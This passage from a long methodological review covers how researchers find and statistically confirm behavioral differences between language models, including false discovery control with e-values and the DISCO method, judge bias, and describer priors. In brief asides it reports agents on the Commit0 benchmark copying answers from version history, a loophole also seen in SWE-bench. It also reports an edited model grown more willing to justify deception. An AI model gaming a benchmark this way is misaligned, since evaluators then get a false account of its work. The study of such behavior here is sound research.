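Pope and colleagues then studied three changes whose side effects nobody knew in advance. In reasoning distillation, developers had trained a small Llama model on step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. In knowledge editing, the researchers altered ten facts stored in another Llama model. In unlearning, developers had trained a third Llama model to forget Harry Potter. The prompts were statements about personality and values, unfinished Wikipedia sentences to complete, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each cell gives the average number of hypotheses confirmed over three runs.

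| Change | Personality and values (135 tested) | Sentence openings (50 tested) | Misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

As expected, the distilled model analyzed the prompt and kept to the subject, while the original digressed into anecdotes. The distilled model also more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own and favored human oversight. The researchers suggest that it picked up these attitudes from DeepSeek's model along with the reasoning.

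Knowledge editing had stranger effects. One of the ten edits taught the model that a certain man was living in Tirana, Albania's capital, when he died. The edited model drifted into Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics on unrelated prompts, and in one group it turned film and television actors into exiles and political prisoners (AUC 0.88). It also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. Results on a conventional test, which only measures how likely the model is to answer "yes" or "no" to the personality statements, changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average.

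The model trained to forget Harry Potter often left sentences unfinished or ended them with vague or false text. None of the confirmed hypotheses from the sentence openings mentions Harry Potter. The effect was mild, with no AUC above 0.65, and it appeared almost entirely on one set of prompts.

The zero in the table is the study's best evidence against false alarms. All 135 hypotheses about personality and values failed in each of the three unlearning runs, even though that test was the most sensitive, with 400 ratings per hypothesis compared with 120 for distillation. The persona results provide little evidence about false alarms because almost every hypothesis there described some real difference. Because the number of ratings varied, the table is only a rough guide to which change was larger. The strongest of 135 hypotheses needs an AUC of about 0.68 to pass with 120 ratings, but only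 0.60 with 400.

In practice, a developer would read a summary that GPT-5 writes from the confirmed hypotheses, and nobody has tested the themes in that summary. Some themes cite a dozen or more hypotheses, but the theme about how openly a model discloses its goals cites only one. The 5% rate applies to the hypotheses, not to the themes.

### How often untested findings fail

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits a fixed list of hypotheses, one per cluster. False discoveries are harder to control when an agent makes up new hypotheses as it goes and uses the results to decide what to try next. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a method for this problem called DISCO.

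They first measured how serious the problem of false discoveries is without a correction. They tested five existing methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behavior, none of which includes a statistical test. The simplest has the model describe itself. The most elaborate, the investigator agent, keeps a research log and uses it to choose its next prompts. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, when an image generator favors cats of a certain color, and which patterns a model can complete symmetrically.

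Nobody has a full list of true answers for such tasks, so the researchers tried to reproduce each finding with 100 new prompts. If a finding is false, its new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About half of the false findings should therefore have p-values above 0.5, while true ones rarely will, so doubling the number above 0.5 estimates how many are false. For example, if 3 of 10 findings have p-values above 0.5, about 6 are false.

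By this estimate, the false discovery rates were about 0.4 to 0.95, though rates for single tasks ranged from 0.08 to 1. In one run, an image model asked to describe its own weaknesses predicted that it would complete fewer than 90% of intricate patterns correctly. It got 99 out of 100 right. The investigator agent claimed that the model had the same weakness with Chinese characters, and the model got 95 out of 100 right.

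### E-values and the eBH rule

DISCO replaces p-values with e-values, which behave like winnings from a bet. The null is the hypothesis that nothing unusual is going on, for example that a model hedges in half of its replies. A gambler who suspects it hedges more often starts with $1 and bets half her money on each reply being hedged, at even odds. Each bet multiplies her money by 1.5 if she wins and by 0.5 if she loses. If the null is true, the average multiplier is 1, so she can't expect to make a profit. If 8 of the first 10 replies are hedged, she has 1.5⁸ × 0.5², or $6.41. If 8 of the next 10 are also hedged, she has $41. The more money she makes, the harder it is to believe the null.

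Formally, an e-value is a number that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 when the null is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null, whereas for p-values small ones are. Madras and colleagues convert one into the other with a formula in which κ, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly to bet:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. This is modest, but e-values from successive batches of fresh replies can be multiplied together, so three batches with a p-value of 0.01 each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. P-values cannot be combined this way, which makes them awkward for an agent that returns to a promising hypothesis to collect more evidence.

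Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values and called the result e-BH, or eBH. The researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the highest rank *k* for which

k × (e-value at rank k) / K ≥ 1 / α

Here α is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept, and K is the number of hypotheses planned for. The top *k* hypotheses are the discoveries. Unlike the original procedure, this one keeps its guarantee no matter how the hypotheses depend on each other.

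For example, ten hypotheses might have e-values of 120, 60, 40 and 20, with the other six at 1. If α is 10%, then 1/α is 10, so the product of rank and e-value must reach 100 if the researcher planned for ten hypotheses and 200 if she planned for twenty.

| Rank | e-value | Rank × e-value | Enough with ten planned | Enough with twenty planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | Yes | No |
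| 3 | 40 | 120 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | No | No |
| 5–10 | 1 | 5–10 | No | No |

The same evidence yields three discoveries in one case and none in the other. A researcher who planned for twenty hypotheses but tested only ten is still held to the stricter standard of evidence set for twenty.

Counting the hypotheses only at the end would let an agent stop as soon as it got lucky. If its first hypothesis reached an e-value of 10, it could stop, state that it had tested one hypothesis, and report a discovery. Otherwise, it would go on to the next. The standard would therefore be most lenient when a high e-value appeared early by chance. The proof behind eBH would also fail, because it requires K, the number of hypotheses, to be independent of the results.

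Madras and colleagues added eBH to the five existing approaches. Each used half its prompts to find hypotheses and half to test them. This brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but true discoveries fell by 36% on average. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that eBH tends to be overcautious, with actual false discovery rates often far below the target. But in Madras and colleagues' experiments, the estimated rate stayed as high as 29% on some image tasks, where they think some hypotheses were too poorly specified to test properly.

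### How DISCO regains power

DISCO lets the agent set K to the number of hypotheses it actually tested, and prevents it from stopping on a lucky result by limiting what it can see. In each round, the agent chooses an old hypothesis or proposes a new one. A separate language model call writes a batch of prompts, the target model answers them, and a test chosen before the first batch produces a p-value. DISCO converts this to an e-value and multiplies it by the hypothesis's e-values from earlier rounds. The agent sees only whether the combined evidence is weak, moderate or strong, not the replies or the exact number.

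DISCO also retires a hypothesis once its total reaches a ceiling, which was 50 in the experiments with language and image models, or after three rounds. Because the agent reacts only to the broad category, the number of hypotheses it goes on to test reveals nothing further about the exact total of any false one. The bound on the false discovery rate is

false discovery rate ≤ α × E + K_max × P

E is the average total of a false hypothesis that stays below the ceiling, P is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the ceiling, and K_max is the most hypotheses the budget allows. A simulation gives both E and P. With α at 5%, a ceiling of 200 and at most 30 hypotheses, one group of settings gives an E of 1.00 and a P of 0.00006, so the bound is 0.05 + 0.0018, or about 5.2%. Another group, with a ceiling of 50 and bolder bets, gives a bound of 12%, so the researcher would have to run the final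 step at a stricter level to guarantee 5%.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions. The first two are the rules just described for retiring hypotheses and hiding the exact totals. The third is that the researcher knows how p-values behave when a hypothesis is false. Slightly randomizing the p-values can ensure this. The fourth is that each reply depends only on its own prompt. This holds for a fixed model that starts every conversation afresh, but may fail if the model retains information from earlier conversations or its developer updates it during the study.

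The experiments used a version of the bound that the researcher computes after the run. This version held with a probability of about 97% on average. The table gives average results per run with a target rate of 10%. "True" findings are those that passed the test on 100 new prompts. The false discovery rates come from the doubling method.

| Method | True discoveries, text | False discovery rate, text | True discoveries, images | False discovery rate, images |
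|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Round-by-round search with K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Round-by-round search, each hypothesis judged alone | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO made about two thirds more true discoveries than the search that fixed K in advance. One of its verified findings is that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an angry one. On the symmetry task, DISCO made only about one true discovery per run, fewer than the investigator agent, although 41% of the agent's findings on that task were false.

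The last row weakens the case for DISCO. The method there accepts any hypothesis whose total reaches 10, without adjusting for how many it has tried, yet it did about as well as DISCO. However, it failed to keep the rate of false discoveries down in simulations where real patterns were rare. The five tasks may have had so many real patterns that most of what an agent proposed was true. A safety team looking for an unusual fault is likely to face conditions closer to the simulations.

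Half of the DISCO runs used a variant that lets the agent see the exact totals and summaries of the replies, under a different form of the guarantee. On the text tasks, these runs made fewer true discoveries despite the extra information, averaging 5.3 compared with 8.9 for the runs without it.

### Testing first and naming afterwards

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, reverses the usual order by testing for differences before describing them. His method, designed for economists, records which of roughly 10,000 features of a sparse autoencoder are active in each text and tests each feature for a difference between two groups. A language model then describes the features that passed. Because the list of features existed before the researcher collected any texts, the hypotheses don't come from the data, and there is no double dipping to correct. The method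 limits the chance of making more than a chosen number of false discoveries, and Carlson reports that it has useful power with only a few hundred texts.

He also wants to avoid the streetlight effect, in which researchers look only where they already expect to find something, though the search is still limited to the autoencoder's features. Even when a feature's difference is real, its description can be wrong, so the method scores each description on texts the describer has not seen.

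### What no correction repairs

All these procedures take the measurements as given. If the judge is wrong in a consistent way, its mistakes will pass every test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two numbers: sensitivity, the share of true cases it recognizes, and specificity, the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is then

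reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model flatters its users in 2% of replies, and the judge correctly flags 90% of those replies (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the rest (its specificity). The judge will flag 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.7%, of all replies, more than three times the true rate. A researcher who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve this equation for the true rate, but estimating them requires a sample that people have also labeled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models and found that without correction, 90% confidence intervals missed the true value every time when the judge was substantially biased.

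When two models are compared, the judge's errors matter most if they differ between the models. Suppose neither model flatters anyone, but the judge mistakes 5% of one model's replies for flattery and 10% of the other's, perhaps because the second model writes more warmly. Collecting more data then makes the false finding look more certain. With 100 replies from each model, the difference is not significant, but with 1,000 from each, the p-value is about 0.00002, and no correction for multiple tests will remove it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction estimated on one model may not fit another. Checks can reveal that a comparison is unreliable, but they can't make it reliable if the judge is poor.

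In Pope and colleagues' design, a judge that guesses cannot make two identical models look different, because it isn't told which model wrote each reply, but it will miss real differences. When the researchers replaced the Qwen judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the average number of confirmed hypotheses per set of prompts fell from 29.3 to 14.0 for knowledge editing and from 3.3 to 0.3 for unlearning. The greater danger in a blind test is that the judge tells the models apart by something other than the trait in the hypothesis. DISCO's replication has a related weakness, because the language model that found a pattern also helps to verify it and could repeat a mistake in how it rates replies. There is little room for this when counting words in recipes, but much more when rating flattery.

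The choice of prompts also limits what a confirmed finding means. A developer who had tested the unlearned model only on statements about values would have found nothing. Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern may hold only for prompts written in a particular way. Their replication can't rule this out, since a language model writes the new prompts from the same description of the pattern. If those prompts always describe a gentle cat as dozing by a fireplace, the orange fur may be due more to the fireplace than to the cat's gentleness.

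A different problem is that a test can confirm a vague hypothesis without showing which part of it is true. Pope and colleagues say that a confirmed hypothesis is a statistically supported indicator of a difference, and that not every clause in it need be accurate. Their hypotheses often combine tone, content and attitude, which gives the judge several ways to recognize a model. When the researchers condensed six hypotheses about the distilled model to one sentence each, the AUC fell by more than 0.1 for two of them, so some of the detail they cut had been helping the judge tell the models apart. DISCO calls for more precision and has the agent commit to a test and a baseline before it sees any replies. Rewording a hypothesis after a failed test and retesting it on the same replies would reintroduce double dipping, and Madras and colleagues leave open how to account for that.

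A false discovery rate can mislead even when it is exactly right. Suppose a method reports ten findings and five are false, a rate of 50%. If it also reports 40 true but obvious findings, such as that the new model uses more headings and bullet points, the rate falls to 10%. The five false findings are still on the list, and they may well be the ones a safety team would act on.

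## Whether the categories come from the data or from the describing model

A language model could have predicted most of the 40 obvious findings in that last example without access to any of the replies. Newer chatbots often use more headings than older ones, for instance, and the describer's training data probably includes that observation. Such a finding can be true and pass every test on held-out data even if the describer did not derive it from the samples. This is a problem for anyone looking for unexpected behavior, because a describer's predictions are based largely on what people have already written.

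### Three meanings of "new"

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it beforehand as the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts how many clicks a headline gets.

Existing evaluations may also not cover a finding. For example, a developer may have heard from users that a model is long-winded but have no test for it.

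Finally, a finding is more likely to come from the data if the describer would have been unlikely to propose it otherwise. For example, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Flash often calls a brave hero Elias Thorne, a name few describers would guess. A description such as "more formal" is less convincing, because a describer might say it about any two chatbots.

A finding can be new in only some of these ways. Nobody running Commit0 knew that agents were copying answers from the version history, and the benchmark had no check for it. But the same loophole had already been found in SWE-bench, so a language model asked how an agent might cheat could well have suggested it.

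In D5, Zhong and colleagues tried to rate novelty directly. They scored hypotheses 0, 1 or 2 by how hard they would be to come up with, for example whether someone who knew the goal could think of one in five minutes without seeing the texts. Scores were higher when the describer had seen the goal, which is reassuring because the goal could also have made it easier to guess hypotheses without using the texts. But the scores reflect what a person could think of, and different things may be obvious to a describer. The raters also had to assume that each hypothesis was true, so "Something can travel faster than light" would count as a meaningful discovery, and a describer could score well by making things up.

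### How a strong expectation can outweigh the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen even if a describer reasons perfectly. Suppose it compares two chatbots and must choose between two hypotheses, that the first is "more formal" and that the first "avoids naming dates". Before reading anything, it gives formality a probability of 0.30 and dates a probability of 0.003. These are its priors. The rule for updating them is

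odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis, divided by how probable it is under the other. The odds start at 0.30/0.003, or 100 to 1 in favor of formality. Suppose the describer reads a batch of replies that is 20 times as probable if the chatbot avoids dates as if it is formal. The odds fall to 100/20, or 5 to 1 in favor of formality. A second, independent batch of the same strength brings them to 5/20, or 4 to 1 in favor of avoiding dates.

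Many real describers never combine evidence across batches. VibeCheck, for example, shows GPT-4o five prompts at a time and keeps the traits that come up most often. If a describer starts every batch at odds of 100 to 1 for formality, it ends each one at 5 to 1. A describer that answers in proportion to those odds would name formality in about 83 of 100 batches and dates in 17. A pipeline that kept only the most frequent answer would choose formality however many batches it read, although an ideal reader that combined the batches would favor dates after two.

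Real describers differ from this ideal in other ways. They usually list several differences, so they may include a less likely one, and both hypotheses can be true at once. The prior also depends on the wording of the prompt, especially if it includes examples. A describer may also weigh the evidence badly or ignore it.

Held-out data does not solve this problem because it tests only the hypotheses on the list. "More formal" may pass because it is true, but "avoids naming dates" is never tested because nobody proposed it. Expectations can also affect the judge. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 did not flag an agent's reading of the version history as a problem.

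### Describers that saw no data

The simplest way to find out how much a describer relies on its prior is to remove the data. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2024) did this on five classification tasks. Three were to identify unhealthy online comments, funny Reddit posts and genuine hotel reviews. The other two were to recognize pneumonia on chest X-rays and to predict which questions about a picture would make GPT-4o hallucinate an object.

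GPT-4o read a description of each task, either alone or with 30 labeled examples, and wrote five hypotheses about what set one class apart. The researchers then used each hypothesis to classify new items. Each class made up half the data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one version, they swapped the labels on all the examples.

| What GPT-4o saw | Accuracy of the best hypothesis | Average accuracy |
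|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 68.6% | 62.1% |
| Description and correctly labeled examples | 68.6% | 62.7% |
| Description and examples with swapped labels | 65.2% | 60.0% |

The examples made almost no difference, even when their labels were swapped (last row). A describer that faithfully reported the swapped data would have produced backward hypotheses, with an accuracy well below 50%. Swapping the labels had even less effect when the researchers wrote the label next to each example instead of sorting the examples into two groups.

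Hotel reviews were a partial exception. Swapping their labels lowered accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points and, in a related test, changed nearly half of the predictions. Perhaps GPT-4o had a weaker idea of what a fake review looks like. The task closest to behavior discovery was about GPT-4o's own mistakes. On that task, GPT-4o's best hypothesis was right 63.7% of the time without examples and 63.8% with them.

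Data did help in choosing between hypotheses, as it had in D3. In another version, GPT-4o received the accuracy scores of its earlier hypotheses and revised them over three rounds. This raised the average accuracy to about 67%, again with or without examples.

These results don't mean that describers always ignore what they read. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, which can be equal even when the hypotheses differ. Their task descriptions also named familiar categories such as "pneumonia", from which a language model can infer much more about what to look for than it can from "model A and model B". A describer without data could guess that a new Gemini version uses more tables, but it couldn't know whether the guess was right. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024, and newer ones may make better use of examples.

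### VibeCheck against a ready-made list

Dunlap and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real differences between models. They had GPT-4o list ten traits on which language models commonly differ, including humor, formality and conciseness. They then measured how well these traits distinguished Llama's answers on Chatbot Arena from GPT-4's and Claude's, compared with the traits VibeCheck had found in the answers themselves.

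| Prompts | Ready-made list | VibeCheck, one round | VibeCheck, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.1% | 68.7% | 80.3% |
| Science and technology | 65.9% | 65.2% | 68.7% |
| Writing | 75.0% | 74.1% | 77.2% |

After one round, the traits that GPT-4o proposed after reading the answers did slightly worse than the ones it had listed without them. VibeCheck did better only after GPT-4o had seen the pairs it was getting wrong and had to propose traits that weren't already on its list. Ruling out the obvious traits seems to have helped it move beyond its first ideas. But showing a model its errors doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues sent misclassified examples back to GPT-4o, its best hypothesis reached 67.2%, compared with 68.7% for a version that saw no examples.

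The comparison also favors VibeCheck because VibeCheck picked its ten traits from a longer list by how well they identified the model, while the ready-made traits went through no such selection. A fairer test would have GPT-4o write thirty generic traits and keep the ten that best identify the model. Some of VibeCheck's advantage of eight percentage points might then disappear.

By a rough count, half of VibeCheck's ten traits have a close counterpart on the ready-made list. The others, such as the use of bold type, are more specific, but VibeCheck's traits predicted users' preferences only about as well as the ready-made list did.

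### VibeCheck against 200 people

Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck with human readers. In an earlier study, 200 annotators each read 100 to 200 questions with answers from both ChatGPT and people, and the study summarized what they noticed in ten points. VibeCheck's traits matched eight of the ten. According to both lists, for example, ChatGPT was more formal and showed less emotion, and people cited more sources.

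Some of the matches are loose. For example, VibeCheck's finding that ChatGPT advises people to seek professional help counts as a match for the human finding that it "shows less bias and harmful information". Three of VibeCheck's top ten traits are also roughly the same, namely that ChatGPT's answers are longer and more thorough.

VibeCheck missed that ChatGPT sticks to the literal question while people wander off it, and that ChatGPT may make up facts. The second omission is serious, since a developer would surely care more about invented facts than about formality. Dunlap and colleagues attribute both omissions to the describing model, because they concern weaknesses that GPT models share. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation for missing the invented facts is that they look like any other facts and GPT-4o had no way to look them up.

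This test can show that a describer misses traits people notice, but not that it finds traits people miss, because those would have no match on the human list. Even the matches may partly reflect the describer's memory of the annotators' findings, which came out in 2023, before GPT-4o's release.

### What changes when the describer reads the data

In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared hypotheses about why reviewers at academic conferences prefer some papers to others. They formed pairs in which one paper had scored much higher than the other. OpenAI's o3-mini read 50 pairs and wrote five hypotheses about the difference, and a language model checked them on 5,000 pairs. Then o3-mini read 50 pairs that none of its hypotheses explained and wrote five more hypotheses. After four rounds, its 20 hypotheses explained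 97% of the pairs.

The researchers also asked o3-mini the question without giving it any papers, to find out what it would have said anyway. They repeated this until they had 5,000 hypotheses, and counted how often each of the 20 appeared among them. They also counted how often reviewers mentioned the same qualities in their written comments.

| Hypotheses | Share without papers | Share with papers | Share of reviewers' comments |
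|---|---|---|---|
| The five that gained most, such as good storytelling | 15% | 61% | 21% |
| The five that lost most, such as theoretical rigor | 68% | 17% | 50% |

When o3-mini was shown no papers, it mostly gave the textbook answer that better papers are more rigorous. When it was shown papers, the hypotheses that explained the most pairs were about presentation and how a paper connects to other work. These hypotheses tended to come from the later rounds, and o3-mini had seldom proposed them without data. This is better evidence than VibeCheck's accuracy that reading the data can lead a describing model away from its usual answers.

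However, the first share measures how often o3-mini proposed an idea, while the second measures how often a judge thought the idea fit a pair. A broad hypothesis like "tells a better story" could therefore gain just because a judge finds it easy to agree with. The judge also read structured summaries written by GPT-4o, which is an odd way to assess storytelling, though judgments based on summaries and on full papers agreed closely. The hypotheses that gained most already made up 15% of o3-mini's answers without papers, so they were not new to it.

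Bao and colleagues go further and suggest that reviewers reward storytelling without admitting it. What reviewers mentioned correlated with o3-mini's output before it was given any papers (0.49), but not with what explained the scores (−0.14). However, with only 20 hypotheses, a correlation of −0.14 is indistinguishable from zero, and it also depends on the same judge.

Developers could use the same control when they compare models. Suppose a describer reports "more formal" in 60 of 100 runs with real replies and 55 of 100 without, and reports "avoids naming dates" in 8 runs with replies and none without. Both claims may be true, but only the second is good evidence that the describer was responding to the data. A stricter control would shuffle the replies between the two models at random. The describer would then see the same subjects and styles but no real difference between the two sets,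 so any difference it still reported would not come from the models' behavior.

### Names for clusters that mean nothing

Researchers can do much the same with clusters. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models*, collected 38,639 short Twitter biographies from people who had mentioned Donald Trump. They sorted the biographies into ten clusters with each of three methods, and into ten more at random. For each cluster, 39 people saw its ten most common words and 20 of its biographies, then named it or wrote "None". ChatGPT did the same task 39 times.

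People rated the most common words of the random clusters about as coherent as those of the real clusters, and both people and ChatGPT named the random clusters fairly consistently. The names were partly justified, because nearly everyone in the data was interested in politics, so "political" was true of any random group. A true and consistent name is therefore not enough to show that a cluster is real. Better evidence is that different clusters get different names. ChatGPT's names for the random clusters were more alike than people's, which suggests that it was better at detecting that these clusters did not differ.

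Miller and Alexander recommend including random clusters in any such study, which would take a developer little effort. If a describer names random groups of chatbot replies as confidently as it names the real groups, its names for the real groups deserve less trust.

ChatGPT also named every cluster from the best of the three methods, including one general cluster that most people left unnamed. It may have found a pattern that people missed, or it may tend to avoid answering "None". Its clearest failure was on a cluster of biographies full of emojis, which it named after what the emojis were about, while people were better at noticing that the biographies all used emojis. This mistake is worrying in a method meant to find behavior, because how a model writes often matters more than its topic.

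### Different describers and different evidence

A cluster's name might seem more trustworthy if two describers both choose it. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) had several OpenAI models name clusters of scientific papers in four fields. The names from three older or smaller models were very close to those from a newer GPT-4o, with average embedding similarities of 0.947 to 0.975.

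But the models may have agreed because they all came from one company and received the same key terms, titles and journal names. The prompt also included an instruction that a label should resemble something "already present in existing ontologies", which favors familiar categories. Such categories suit a library catalog, but a team looking for unknown behavior should probably ask for unfamiliar ones.

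Changing the evidence affected the labels more than changing the model did. When the describing model was given only the titles of the most cited papers, similarity to the usual labels fell to between 0.917 and 0.924. Those titles could be misleading, as in one cluster of cancer research where the most cited papers didn't mention the heart, although cardiology terms appeared throughout the rest. The labels therefore depended on which part of the data the model was given.

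Murray and colleagues then tested whether people could match the names to the clusters. Annotators saw a cluster's main papers and journals and picked the right name out of four 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the field. With lists of key terms instead of names, they were right 70% to 94% of the time. The wrong options came from random clusters in the same field, so a roughly correct name would often have been enough. This kind of test can detect a name that fits a different cluster, but not one that omits the most unusual thing about its own cluster.

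The form of the evidence matters too. In *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini described clusters in tables of data about penguins, bank customers, food and shoppers. It was most reliable when it received averages and other statistics that a program had already calculated. When it had to work from a sample of the rows, it was vaguer, missed a strong link between housing loans and whether bank customers opened a deposit, and occasionally added themes that the data did not support. It also failed to recognize that one cluster of penguins contained several species, whichever kind of data it received, though it did note that the birds varied. (Species was apparently not one of the six attributes it could see, so this was a hard test.)

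This suggests computing measurable differences between chatbots before asking a model for a description. A model given the fact that dates appear in 2% of one chatbot's replies and 30% of the other's is much less likely to fall back on a vague description such as "more formal". The drawback is that someone has to decide what to count, such as dates, in advance.

### Behaviors without a familiar name

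Planted behaviors could provide a sharper test, but many that researchers have used are easy to name, such as SYND5's sports texts or the atheist persona. Finding one of these shows that a describer can choose the right idea from among familiar ones.

Odd combinations, such as the Croatian texts with emojis that a sparse autoencoder found, come closer to testing whether a method can find what a describer would not have guessed, because hardly anyone would propose them without evidence, even though their parts are familiar. For a still harder test, researchers could plant a pattern that takes a whole sentence to explain, such as ordering the items in every list by the length of their last word. They would also need a judge that could recognize a correct description in unfamiliar words, which may be just as difficult.

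### Finding the pattern before naming it

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are particularly good at finding unknown concepts, because they provide a long list of candidates from which a program can select. These networks had done badly in several large tests where researchers chose the concept beforehand, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player. On 113 such classification tasks, for example, a classifier that used an autoencoder's features did no better than one that used the language model's own internal activity.

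In the headline example, a program picks the features that best predict clicks, and a language model then describes them. Peng and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the method, report that it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, and that raters found its hypotheses more helpful. A similar analysis of the human ratings used to train chatbots found that raters often preferred toxic replies and tended to reject replies that stressed environmental sustainability.

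When a language model proposes the hypotheses, its prior may lead it to leave out "avoids naming dates." If an autoencoder has a feature for dates, a program will select that feature when its frequency differs between the two models being compared, whether or not anyone expected the difference. The describing model's prior can then affect only the feature's name, which may be wrong.

The describing model can still name a feature quite badly, for example by calling it "more general". Researchers can check the name on new texts, as Carlson does, or drop the feature once it has a name and test the hypothesis directly. As Peng and colleagues point out, an unreliable feature does less harm here than in a task that depends on the feature throughout, because a later test can catch the mistake.

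Autoencoders also have a prior, in a sense, because they are limited to the features they learned in training. In Kempf and colleagues' comparisons, the autoencoder was about as accurate as the language model. Avoiding the describing model's prior therefore doesn't guarantee better results, but the two methods make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both.

### Familiar words and human expectations

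A familiar description can still convey an unexpected fact. DISCO's finding about gentle orange cats uses only ordinary words, but few people would have guessed it. A developer may also be surprised to learn that a new version has become more formal, even though a describer could have said the same of any model. The developer needs to know whether the claim is true of this model, and can test it on held-out data.

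The reply fails when a familiar description replaces a more specific one, as with the hypotheses that passed Pope and colleagues' tests but missed the planted persona. A developer who reads that a model has "stronger opinions" may stop before finding out what those opinions are.

Human analysts also bring expectations to the data. Miller and Alexander cite research showing that people tend to sort complicated data along a single dimension that depends on their experience, and that they see patterns in noise. Many of their human reviewers seem to have looked for political views and overlooked a cluster of quotations that ChatGPT named correctly. It would be unfair to hold describing models to a standard that human analysts don't meet.

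ChatGPT's names were more consistent across 39 runs than the names 39 people gave, because each person had different expectations, while the runs all reflected more or less the same ones. This consistency makes a study easier to repeat, but if many developers use the same few describers, they will tend to overlook the same things. Using describers from different companies may help less than it seems, since models from different companies also give similar answers to open-ended questions. A person who reads some of the raw replies before seeing the describer's list is likely to miss different things.
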